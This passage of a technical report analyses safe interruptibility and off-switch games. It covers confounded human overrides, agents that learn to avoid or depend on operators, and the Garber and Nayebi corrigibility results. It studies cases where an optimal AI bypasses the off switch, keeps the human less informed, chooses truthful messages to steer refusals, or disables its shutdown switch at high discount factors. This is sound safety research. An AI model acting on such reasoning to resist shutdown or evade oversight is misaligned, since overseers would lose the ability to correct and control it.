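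κ = (1 − d_T)(2 − d_O).

If κ is below 1 and the exploration policy can lead from any hidden state to any other, the average loss from using a window is at most

4 r_max κᴺ / (1 − γ)²,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward and the count starts once the window is full. For the switching guard, the overlaps are 0.6 and 0.4, which gives κ = 0.64. A guaranteed loss of at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 then needs N = 19. With two possible readings and two actions, there are 2³⁹ such windows, or about 550 billion, compared with 4,800 cells for the rounded beliefs. Kara and Yüksel note that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the window, while the error from forgetting shrinks exponentially.

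The bound is often far too pessimistic. For a guard who stays all day, κ is 1.6, so the formula gives no guarantee, yet the table shows the two filters approaching each other. Kara and Yüksel tested a machine-repair problem with a noisy sensor, and longer windows reduced the loss even though κ was above 1 in two of their three versions.

Their theorems also bound how far interruptions can move the learned values. Averaged over windows, the values learned at any fixed θ lie within 2 r_max κᴺ / (1 − γ)² of the optimal ones. The values learned at two different θ therefore differ, on the same average, by at most twice this amount, which shrinks to zero as the window grows.

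This is weaker than safe interruptibility, because a fixed window may leave a permanent shortfall. Safe interruptibility also requires θ to tend to 1, but the window theorem assumes a fixed exploration policy under which every hidden state has a positive long-run probability. If the override keeps the agent out of L, the long-run probability of L tends to zero as θ rises. In the limit, the learned prior gives L probability zero, which no readings can raise under Bayes' rule.

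### Merging histories that have the same values

Beliefs and windows are both meant to preserve what the agent can predict. But Q-learning only needs the right values, and two histories can have the same values and still have different futures. Majeed's thesis, *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), studies Q-learning in "Q-uniform" decision processes, where all histories that share a table entry have the same optimal value for each action. The merged process need not be an MDP. One example takes a process that depends on its whole history and reduces it to three states.

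Suppose two rooms look the same to the agent, and rewards are not discounted. In one room, pressing a lever gives an immediate reward of 0.5. In the other, it gives no immediate reward but leads to a place where the agent can collect 0.5. Interruptions may change how often the agent is in each room, and therefore the average immediate reward for pressing the lever, but they don't change the value of pressing it. Once the agent has learned that place's value, the Q-learning target averages 0.5 in each room.

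In general, this condition restores the step of the 2016 proof that failed at the fork. The argument is this report's own. Let s be the label that the agent uses for history h, and let s′ and h′ be the next label and history. Since Q⋆(h, a) is the expected reward plus γ times the best value at h′, the expected error of the target is

E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) | h, a] − Q⋆(h, a) = γ E[maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − maxₐ′ Q⋆(h′, a′) | h, a].

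All histories with the same label have the same Q⋆, so the right-hand side is at most γ times the largest error in the table. This is condition 3 of Lemma 12, and it holds after every history and under every behaviour policy. If there are finitely many labels and the agent keeps trying every action under each one, the table converges to Q⋆ even as θ tends to 1. The condition fails at the fork because "grab" is worth 0.5 after "go" and 0 after "detour".

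The argument still works approximately when merged histories have slightly different optimal values. If these values differ by at most Δ, every learned value ends up within Δ/(1 − γ) of the correct one. At γ = 0.9, a difference of 0.01 can cause an error of up to 0.1. Interruptions can move the learned values only within this range. Unlike the window theorem, this bound does not require the exploration policy to converge.

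Suitable labels are hard to find because the condition they must meet refers to the optimal values. The agent is still trying to learn those values, so a designer usually can't check the condition in advance. Majeed's guarantees also assume that the agent already has an appropriate way of merging histories. In the thesis, Majeed offers ideas for learning one and presents them as foundations for future algorithms.

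### What holds beyond tables

Most practical agents compute values from features of the input instead of storing them in a table. In the simplest version, the value is a weighted sum of fixed features, and learning adjusts the weights. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, analyses this case when the agent's state doesn't determine the probabilities of what comes next.

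The most general result concerns policy evaluation, which estimates the value of the policy that generates the data. The feature weights converge if long-run averages settle, the influence of the past fades fast enough, and no feature duplicates a combination of the others. In the limit, they give approximate values for an MDP built from long-run averages, like the one in the theorem for tables. The error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the error of the best possible fit.

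For an interrupted agent, however, the policy that generates the data includes the overrides, so this method's learned values count interruptions as losses, as Sarsa's do. The error bound also weights each situation by how often it occurs in the data. If an override keeps the agent away from a place, the learned values there can be badly wrong without much effect on the bound.

When the features come from a finite window of a POMDP, Kara splits the error into one part due to the features and another due to the forgotten past. Filter stability again controls the second part. The averages are guaranteed to settle if some action has a fixed positive minimum probability after every history and the hidden state's transitions satisfy a similar condition. Random exploration provides such a minimum for the actions at any fixed θ, but that minimum shrinks to zero as θ tends to 1.

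Q-learning with features may not converge, even in an ordinary MDP. Kara identifies three cases in which it does. In the first, the rewards and transitions fit the features perfectly. In the second, the features only mark the cells of a grid, so the method is tabular again and the results above apply. In the third, the exploration policy covers the features well enough compared with every greedy policy that learning could produce.

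Interruptions make this last condition harder to meet. The condition requires γ²Σ_greedy to be smaller than Σ_explore, where each Σ is a matrix of average products of features under the policy in its subscript. Suppose an agent has two actions, with separate weights for each, and explores them equally. By this report's calculation, each action must have a probability above γ². At γ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.25, and both actions meet it without interruptions. If a button that forces one action is always down, the other has a probability of (1 − θ)/2, so the condition fails once θ reaches 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.81, which two actions can't both exceed even without a button.

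Kara's theorems cover only fixed features, so they don't apply to a recurrent network that learns its own summary of the past. Such a network may approximate a belief state in practice, but the theorems don't guarantee that interruptions leave its values unchanged.

### A sharper belief makes avoidance more precise

Adding a belief filter does not make an agent safely interruptible if its learning target includes the effects of interruptions. Sarsa, for example, is not safely interruptible even in a fully observed MDP, where the agent is certain of the state at every step and no filter could give it a better belief.

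Better beliefs can help such an agent avoid people, as the doorway light did. At the checkpoint, the robot took the long route if it believed the probability that the guard was on duty was above 2/9. Suppose he is there in 10% of runs, and the robot gets several readings from the 80% accurate sensor before it reaches the fork.

| Readings before the fork | Runs with the guard on duty in which the robot meets him | Average reward over all runs |
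|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.93 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.97 |

The same readings make no difference to a one-step Q-learner, which takes the short route whatever it believes about the guard.

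## What if the human presses the button because of something the agent cannot see?

If the human acts on information the agent lacks, the agent's data can make a dangerous action look safe, and more memory may not correct this. The results for histories and beliefs assumed that the decision to override depends only on what the agent has observed. A person who stops a robot because of a wet floor outside its camera's view breaks that assumption.

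Statisticians call this confounding. A hidden factor, here the wet floor, influences both the action the robot executes and the reward that follows. Zhang and Bareinboim (2016), in *Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders*, point out that a POMDP need not involve confounding, even if the agent knows nothing about the state. The fork was a POMDP without confounding, because the override there didn't depend on anything hidden.

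Under the 2016 definition, the human can press the button for any reason, as long as the press appears in the history that the function I depends on. A problem arises when the human stops the robot through another channel, such as a joystick, and the software stores the resulting action and reward but not the interruption.

### A hazard that only the human sees

The calculations for the hazard example and its variants are this report's own. At each step a hazard is present with probability 1/2, whatever happened before. "Go" gives a reward of 1 if the step is safe and 0 if it isn't, while "stop" always gives 0.6. A robot that can't see the hazard gets an average reward of 0.5 by going, so it should stop.

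The human sees every hazard and presses the button, which forces "stop" with probability θ. The software records the executed action but not the press. In safe steps the robot executes every "go" it chooses, but in hazardous ones it executes only a fraction 1 − θ of them. The average reward recorded for "go" is therefore

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − θ)) = 1/(2 − θ),

which is 0.67 at θ = 0.5 and 0.91 at θ = 0.9. Once θ exceeds 1/3, this average is above 0.6 and a Q-learner learns to go. When the human leaves, it earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.6. Slower schedules for θ don't help, because the average depends only on θ and not on how often the robot explores.

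While the human is present, going is the better choice. It earns 0.5 + 0.3θ per step, or 0.77 at θ = 0.9, and this also exceeds 0.6 once θ is above 1/3. So one-step Q-learning has arrived at the int-optimal policy, although its target never includes an interruption. The robot now relies on the human to catch its mistakes. Langlois and Everitt warned against such reliance, but the agent in their model sees every state that an override can depend on.

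A malicious operator could produce the opposite error by pressing the button only in safe steps, which would make "go" appear to yield 0.09 at θ = 0.9. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe safely interruptible agents as resilient to operators who behave arbitrarily badly, but that resilience depends on their assumption that the agents see the full state.

### Why memory and pruning do not help

In the fork example, the agent only needed to remember its last action. Here the hazard is independent of everything in the robot's past, so the probability of a hazard is still 1/2 even given the robot's complete history. Safe Sarsa has the same problem because it learns the same average for "go".

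Pruning, which fixed the problem for independent learners by deleting interrupted steps, doesn't help either. The deleted steps are all forced stops, which give a reward of 0.6 like any other stop. Every executed "go" stays in the data, so the average reward for "go" remains 1/(2 − θ).

### Recording the press

Now suppose the robot sees the button's position before it acts. Its table has separate entries for pressed and unpressed steps. "Go" is worth 1 when the button is up and 0 when it is down, which the robot learns when the override fails. These values don't depend on θ, and the 2016 theorem for Q-learning applies again. The robot goes when the button is up, stops when it is down, and earns (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 per step.

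If the human presses the button because of a hazard the robot cannot see, the robot can use the button to detect hazards. Suppose it can choose between two workplaces that differ only in whether a human is there. The supervised one is worth 0.8 per step and the other 0.6, so the robot would give up to 0.2 per step to stay where it is supervised.

The robot also does badly if the human leaves without notice. The button then stays up, so the robot goes at every step and earns 0.5. If its table entry is a plain average, stopping won't look better until the robot has gone four times as often without the human as it did with her. A light showing whether she is on duty would let the robot keep separate entries for unsupervised steps, but it would still need unsupervised experience to fill them.

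Engineers could instead let the learning software use the button press but hide it from the policy. The software would average the values of "go" with the button up and with it down, weighting them by how often the button is in each position, not by how often the robot managed to go in each case. This gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, the correct value for a robot without a hazard detector. The method, called back-door adjustment, works because once the button is down, whether the override takes effect depends only on chance.

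The table compares the three designs at θ = 0.9. The last column shows how much reward per step the robot would give up to work where there is a human.

| Use of the press | Learned policy | Reward with the human | Reward after she leaves | Price paid for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | always go | 0.77 | 0.5 | up to 0.31 |
| Visible to the policy | go if the button is up | 0.8 | 0.5 | up to 0.2 |
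| Used only to correct the values | always stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

The third design is the only one that is safe after the human leaves, but it gives up the benefit of what she knows.

### Does the robot seek interruption?

Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that would not learn to "prevent or induce" interruptions. Their formal definition allows a robot to give up reward to work beside a human, even though it will be interrupted more often there, which seems to conflict with that aim. The definition compares the agent with the best policy when the override is switched off but the button is still visible, and that policy also chooses to work beside the human.

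The robot that sees the button benefits from the press, not the override, because it would stop anyway when the button is down. If engineers gave it its own hazard sensor, both workplaces would be worth 0.8 and it would no longer prefer the supervised one. The robot without a record of the press fails more clearly. It overvalues the supervised workplace only because the override has removed hazards from its data.

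Even the preference the definition allows could cause trouble, because a robot that gains 0.2 per step from a person's presence has a reason to keep her from leaving.

The agent may also learn to do the opposite of what the human indicates. Zhang and Bareinboim simulated a physician whose choice of treatment depends on a patient's mood and finances, which the hospital doesn't record. Standard learning algorithms did no better than random treatment. They then recorded the physician's intended treatment, which they call the intuition, before the algorithm chose one. They proved that adding the intuition to the state never makes the best achievable policy worse. In their simulation, it raised one algorithm's total reward from about 13,300 to 20,300.

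This physician was usually wrong. In the published reward table, for patients with low levels of a steroid hormone, following the intended treatment gives a good result with probability 0.25, ignoring the physician gives 0.55, and choosing the other treatment gives 0.85. The algorithm could therefore use the physician's intention to tell which treatment to avoid. Similarly, if the human pressed the button mostly in safe steps, a Q-learner that sees the button would learn to go when it is down. The override would usually stop the agent, but its base policy would be to disobey.

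### Inferring the hazard from an interruption

The standard belief filter leaves out the policy, which is no longer correct once the human knows more than the agent. Let c(x) be the probability that she presses the button in hidden state x. If the agent sees whether the override took effect but not the press itself, the corrected update is

b′(x′) ∝ Σₓ b(x) L(x) P(x′, o | x, a),

where L(x) = θc(x) after an interruption and L(x) = 1 − θc(x) otherwise. The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. If c(x) is the same for every x, L cancels and the standard filter returns.

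In the hazard example, an interruption proves that there is a hazard. If the human is watching and does not interrupt, the probability that the step is safe rises to 1/(2 − θ). This equals the biased value of "go", so that value is correct for such a step but wrong when nobody is watching.

The update requires a model of when people intervene. *MILE* (2025) trains such a model for robots, and the people in its ten-person user study intervened around 30–40% of the time. People's interventions may also be mistaken. In an eight-person study with simulated robots, *Q-OIL* (2026) estimates that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections.

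These figures come from different tasks, but they show how much a fallible human could reduce the button's value. If she presses in 40% of steps and is right 69.9% of the time, the visible button is worth about 0.02 per step instead of 0.2. At the lower end of both ranges, it is worth nothing, because stopping is better whether or not she presses.

Correct inference can conflict with the aim of not learning from interruptions. Suppose a hazard now lasts all day and is present on 20% of days. The human presses the button in every hazardous step and, by mistake, in 5% of safe ones. After one interruption, the probability of a hazard is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), or about 83%. If engineers then switch off the override, the robot should stop, because the expected reward for going is now about 0.17. A robot that did not learn from the interruption would still calculate an expected reward of 0.8 and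 go.

Safe interruptibility allows the robot to remember what past interruptions revealed about the floor. But from the same interruptions, the robot can also learn that this operator is strict or watches a particular corridor, and so that more interruptions are likely there. A robot that updates by Bayes' rule can't learn about the floor without also learning about the operator. Whether it uses what it learned about the operator to avoid them depends on its learning target, as it did with the doorway light.

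### Who chose the action?

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) studies a related question about models that learn by predicting an expert's behaviour. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on the expert's choices isn't told where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts with certainty that this box holds the prize, because the chosen box always did in its training data.

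Their solution is to treat the model's own action as a causal intervention, written do(a). This removes one factor from Bayes' rule:

P(x | a, o) ∝ P(x) P(a | x) P(o | x, a)

P(x | do(a), o) ∝ P(x) P(o | x, a).

The right rule for an interrupted agent depends on who chose the action. If a human who sees the hazard forces an action, that action is evidence about the hazard, so the calculation should include the factor P(a | x). If the agent chooses the action itself, its choice is not evidence, but the human's decision not to intervene still is.

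The 2016 scheme makes forced actions look like the agent's own decisions, which amounts to using the second rule for both. This loses no information if the override depends only on the agent's history, but if the human knows something outside that history, the scheme discards what the agent could have learned from her intervention.

An agent can also make the reverse mistake. Suppose a robot chooses to stop in 10% of steps, θ is 0.9, and the log doesn't show who chose each stop. After the robot's own random stop, a model trained on this log would assign a 90% probability to a hazard. The correct figure is 9%, because the human was watching and no override took effect. Ortega and colleagues distinguish these self-delusions from confounding in recorded data, which inflates the value of "go".

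### Correcting data when the press is missing

Even if nobody recorded the presses, engineers may want to use old data to estimate how the robot would perform without supervision, which researchers call off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, weights each recorded run by how much more or less likely its actions would be under the new policy than under the one that produced them.

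The usual weights are wrong if the old policy used hidden information. Suppose a robot always tried to go, and its log shows that it went in a fraction 1 − θ/2 of steps. The usual weight is then 1/(1 − θ/2), and the estimate for always going is again 1/(2 − θ). The correct weights are 1 in safe steps and 1/(1 − θ) in hazardous ones. They would give an estimate of 0.5, but calculating them requires knowing which steps were hazardous.

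Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019) show in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* that this error can be arbitrarily large. They also prove that engineers can sometimes avoid it by using the observations before and after an action as two noisy views of the hidden state. The earlier observation must help to predict the later one in enough detail that certain probability matrices are invertible. A wet floor that lasts several steps and leaves tyre marks might meet this condition. The original hazard doesn't, because it is drawn afresh at each step, a case that Tennenholtz and colleagues explicitly exclude.

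They tested a version of the method on ten million simulated medical histories of four steps each. In a typical environment, importance sampling became less accurate as confounding grew stronger, and eventually ranked the worse of two policies first, while their estimate stayed accurate. In an environment they had searched for, their estimate became unstable under strong confounding because the matrices were nearly impossible to invert. *A Minimax Learning Approach to Off-Policy Evaluation* (Shi, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) extends this line of work beyond small tables with "bridge functions", which link the value of the new policy to the distribution of the observed data.

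When no such repair is available, engineers can calculate a range of possible values. Suppose the log shows which "go" proposals the human overrode. At most a fraction θ/2 of all proposals are missing an outcome, and each missing reward lies between 0 and 1, so the true value of "go" is between 0.5 and 0.5 + θ/2. Engineers can conclude that stopping is better only if θ is below 0.2. At θ = 0.9, the range is 0.5 to 0.95, and the data don't show which action is better.

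Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how strongly the hidden factor affects the human's decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting more data if the range is still too wide to rule out that the hidden factor explains the result. The range is more likely to be this wide in long tasks. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) found that even a small hidden influence can cause a large error if it affects every decision in a run. Their method gives useful bounds when the hidden influence affects mainly one decision.

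### Human takeovers in robot learning

Robotics researchers often let a person take control during training, then train the robot on both its own actions and the person's. *ReF-HIL* (2026) warns that when a human rescues the robot, the eventual success can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that preceded it. For example, if a robot pushes a cup to the edge of a table and a person saves it nine times out of ten, a training target that includes the final outcome values the push at 0.9.

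This inflation can occur even when the robot sees everything, because the robot can learn that mistakes do little harm while someone is there to correct them. One-step Q-learning would also value the push highly if the robot can make the same rescue itself. That high value would be correct for the best policy, but not for a robot that hasn't yet learned the rescue.

Confounding adds a further error if the person can see which cups are still recoverable. Suppose half are, and she tries to rescue only those. Her rescues then always succeed in the data, but a robot that can't tell the cups apart would succeed only half the time.

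Removing the human data isn't necessarily better. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, compared value estimates for a robot wiping handwriting off a board. The estimator trained without human experience overvalued a half-clean board, while the one trained with it followed the robot's progress more closely. But an estimator that averaged returns over all the data gave noisy values, because successful recoveries were mixed with failures.

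Some methods deliberately treat a takeover as a judgement on the robot. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) trains a value network to give the human's actions positive values and the overridden robot actions negative ones. In the hazard example, scoring each overridden "go" at −1 would lower the average score for "go" over all proposals to 0.05 at θ = 0.9. The robot would then stop, which is the right choice once the human has left. But if the learning target carries these negative scores back to earlier decisions, the robot also has a reason to avoid places where people intervene.

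*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses a person's corrections to estimate what they value, so that the robot will need fewer corrections. This is a legitimate way to reduce interruptions, provided the robot improves its behaviour and doesn't simply evade the person.

Another option is to automate the decision to intervene. *UniIntervene* (2026) replaces the human's judgement with a learned estimate that triggers a correction when the robot stops making progress. If the trigger uses only what the robot has observed, the confounding disappears and I is again a function of the history. But such a trigger can't stop the robot because of a wet floor outside its camera's view.

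## Do agents that reason about the human accept shutdown under partial observability?

These agents accept shutdown if the human knows at least as much as they do, or if their utility function rewards waiting for her decision strongly enough. An agent that knows something the human doesn't may serve her better by sometimes acting without asking, even if she is perfectly rational.

The safely interruptible agents discussed so far tolerate overrides because their learning targets exclude the overrides. The agents in this section take the off switch into account when they choose actions.

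### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that works for a human but is unsure what she wants. The robot is considering an action worth U to her, where U may be negative. It can take the action and bypass her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off. She knows U, and both want to maximize the payoff.

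Let π(U) be the probability that she allows an action worth U. Waiting then beats the robot's better alternative by

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is not negative. With such a human, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1).

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting is worth 4 on average and switching off is worth 0, but waiting for the human to decide is worth 7 because she blocks the action when it is bad. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the robot should wait only if e is below 0.3. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time.

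A robot thus has less reason to wait for a fallible human as it learns more about her preferences. A robot with no uncertainty should wait only if the human is perfectly rational (Corollary 1). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that waiting is never optimal for such a robot if the human's rationality is bounded. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

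Her decision must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than the robot's best alternative.

### When both sides have private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. A hidden state determines the payoffs, and the human and the AI each receive their own observation of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off, as before. The human and the AI share a payoff, asking carries no penalty, the game lasts one round, and both know its rules. An optimal policy pair consists of one policy for the human and one for the AI that together give the highest average payoff.

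In the File Deletion Game, a human wants to delete some files from her computer, which runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only she knows which. The AI has code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Human's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
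| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, her answers stay the same, but she no longer blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where it is worth 3. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal policy pair, and in it the AI bypasses the off switch half the time.

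| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 0.5 |
| AI always asks | 1 |
| AI asks only about modern code | 1.75 |
| Both sides know everything | 2 |

The human is rational, and the AI shares her goals. The AI runs legacy code without asking her because she would have to answer without knowing the code type, and her answer would be wrong on both versions. The drawback is that legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0, which she would have prevented had she known the code type.

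If she knows the AI's policy, she can also infer from the question that the code is modern. But the result doesn't depend on this inference. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what the AI's choice to ask reveals. In this game she gives the same answers, so the AI still does best by running legacy code without asking.

### More information can reduce deference

If the AI's observation adds nothing to what the human's observation reveals about the state, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits (Proposition 4.3). This extends the original off-switch result to a human who doesn't know the full state. If instead the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

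Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI wait less. Garber and colleagues show this with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Human's version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI always asks, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0. Asking about type A would then change the outcome only on 1.0, where she would block it even though it is worth running. The AI therefore runs type A at once and asks only about type B, for an average of 4/3. If a rule forced the AI to always ask, seeing the whole number would still raise the average from 1 to 7/6, but that is 1/6 less than without the rule.

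Giving the AI less information can have the same effect. For example, a bug-fixing assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs asks when there are few or some, but one that can't tell "some" from "many" asks only when there are few.

When the human and the AI both play optimally, giving either side better information never lowers the payoff (Theorem 4.7). Here "better" means that one could recreate the old observations by adding noise to each side's new ones separately. But a human who ignores what the AI's question reveals is not playing optimally, and giving her more information can lower the payoff. An AI that maximises the payoff may then have a reason to keep her less informed.

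Communication has similar effects. If the AI can report its whole observation, there is an optimal pair of policies in which it always waits, and the average payoff in the File Deletion Game rises to 2. If the human can report hers, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits.

Letting an AI send a limited set of messages to the human can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI sees one of three signals. If it can't send messages, it always asks the human. If it can send one of two messages, they argue, it asks after only two of the signals. Their proof leaves out policies that send the same message for two signals. By this report's calculation, one of these policies always asks and earns 39/4, which ties with the policy they call optimal. Raising one payoff for the signal with probability 1 − 2p from 1/(1 − 2p) to 1.5/(1 − 2p) breaks the tie and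 restores their result. The other two signals each have probability p.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two AIs that can each ask for supervision and are unsure whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, an AI becomes more willing to ask as the human becomes less rational.

Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that skips the question only when this helps the human can still be a concern, because the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. They leave for future work games with several rounds and how often such examples arise in practice.

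### Rewarding the AI for waiting

If the human's judgement doesn't give the AI enough reason to wait, the AI's utility could, but this is hard to arrange. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can prevent a button press, cause one or leave the button alone. Under Thornley's conditions, which include indifference to the act of manipulating the button itself, the agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one.

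Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* therefore gives the AI a separate reward for waiting. It aims to meet five criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015: the AI should shut down when asked, not prevent shutdown, not cause it, build only successors that also comply, and otherwise pursue its task. The utility is a weighted sum of five terms, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅:

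- U₁, deference, is +1 if the AI waits and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
- U₂, access to the switch, is 0 if the AI leaves the estimated chance that the switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- U₃, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
- U₄, caution, penalises changes in how well the AI could achieve a set of other goals, estimated from its beliefs.
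- U₅ is the ordinary task payoff, between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅ and must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c_min|,

where c_min is the penalty in U₄ closest to zero that can occur. These gaps are meant to stop a lower term from outweighing a higher one.

In the File Deletion Game, B is 5, and with c_min = −1 the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy all three conditions. If the AI runs the code without asking, its first term falls from +23 to −23, while the task payoff can differ by at most 10, so it always asks. By Theorem 1, every optimal policy in a single round waits, whatever each side observes and even if the human is often wrong. Nayebi points out that this avoids the reversals that Garber and colleagues found.

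How asking the human affects the average payoff depends on whether the AI also tells them the code type. By this report's calculation, the average is 2 if it does and only 1 if it doesn't, compared with the 1.75 the AI could achieve without asking.

The caution term could also discourage useful messages. The proof assumes that some truthful message always brings this penalty to zero, but the penalty also depends on the human's reply. If running the approved code would affect the other goals more than a refusal would, the AI would score better if the human refused, because caution outweighs the task. It could then choose true statements that lead her to refuse.

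Waiting doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi gives the example of a human who always approves an action worth −2 even though shutdown is worth −1. To prove that the average task payoff is at least zero, he assumes that the human refuses the action whenever shutdown is better given her information, and that immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average.

### Errors and longer games

A trained AI will only approximate this utility. Let ε_model be the largest error in its learned utility, and ε_ctrl the amount by which its policy falls short of the best possible. In a single round, the probability that it fails to wait, lies or incurs a caution penalty is at most

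(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the safety margins are Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = |c_min|α₄ − 2Bα₅. With the weights above they are 1, 3 and 1, so if both errors are 0.01 the bound is about 12%. Wider margins lower it, but larger weights also magnify errors in the learned terms. The abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but the theorem limits the error in every possible history, so a low average error on test data isn't enough.

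The multi-step version adds repeated observations, the creation of sub-agents, and a meter for gradual loss of human control. The theorem assumes that sub-agents inherit the same five terms. Each margin must now exceed

ε₀ = 2γB_max/(1 − γ), with B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅,

so that gains in later rounds can't justify a violation now. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 if c_min = −1, and suggests clipping the rewards otherwise. But this considers the weights one at a time. Δ₃ is less than α₄, while the ordering makes B_max more than 4α₄, so Δ₃ can exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which requires γ < 1/9. Including the condition on Δ₁ lowers the limit to 1/11. At that value, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of its size.

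Clipping rewards can't extend the proof to the discount factors (γ) that developers normally use, such as 0.99. If every reward lies between −M and M, the agent gains at most 2M in the round when it waits. The corresponding bound for all later rounds combined is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M once γ reaches 1/2.

The AI may have a reason to misbehave at high γ. It earns α₁ in each round it waits, and these rewards stop if the human shuts it down. Suppose it expects a shutdown but could disable the switch by acting once without approval. By this report's calculation, it would lose less than 5α₁ by doing so. In a long game with γ = 0.99, the later rewards for waiting are worth up to 99α₁, and still more than 49α₁ if the task goes as badly as possible. The AI would therefore disable the switch and then wait for approval in every later round.

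The other multi-step bounds are weak even where the margins are large enough:

- The bound on the probability of any failure contains the sum 1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾ over T rounds. At γ = 0.05 and T = 10, this multiplies the error by more than 500 billion.
- If no failure occurs, the probability that the loss-of-control meter, which runs from 0 to 1, ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and 100 rounds, that is 99.6%.
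- The guarantee of a net benefit requires the worst average task payoff without a failure to be at least B. Since B is also the maximum, the two must be equal, and the formula then allows no error at all.

### Limits in open-ended settings

The guarantees apply to an AI that keeps its original utility. If an attacker can rewrite the AI, no general procedure can decide whether the resulting agent will ever violate the criteria. Nayebi proves this by constructing an agent that violates them only if a given program halts. A procedure that could classify every such agent would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

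He proves that a randomised check over a fixed number of steps can run in polynomial time without revealing the agent's weights or its users' data. But an agent that an attacker has programmed to misbehave one step after those would still pass.

He also says that existing measures of truthfulness and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. He adds that continuous actions, as in robotics, need a different caution term. He suggests widening the gaps between the weights automatically as γ approaches 1, but for the reason given above, this wouldn't fix the current proof.

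These calculations apply to the July 2025 version. The November 2025 revision changed the abstract's claim from the first implementable framework for corrigibility to the "first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". No critique of the proofs seems to have been published yet.

### How these guarantees differ from safe interruptibility

The results in this section are about what an optimal player chooses, given its beliefs and utility, whereas safe interruptibility is about what an agent learns while people override it.

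| | Safe interruptibility | Off-switch games | Separate reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agent tolerates the human's control | its learning leaves overrides out | her decision is informative | waiting earns utility |
| What the human must be like | no rationality needed | rational enough, and at least as well informed | anyone, though a good outcome needs vigilance |
| What hidden information can do | distort the learned values | make bypassing her optimal | lower the payoff if the AI can't share it |
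| Can an optimal agent bypass the human? | yes | yes, if it has private information | not in a single round |

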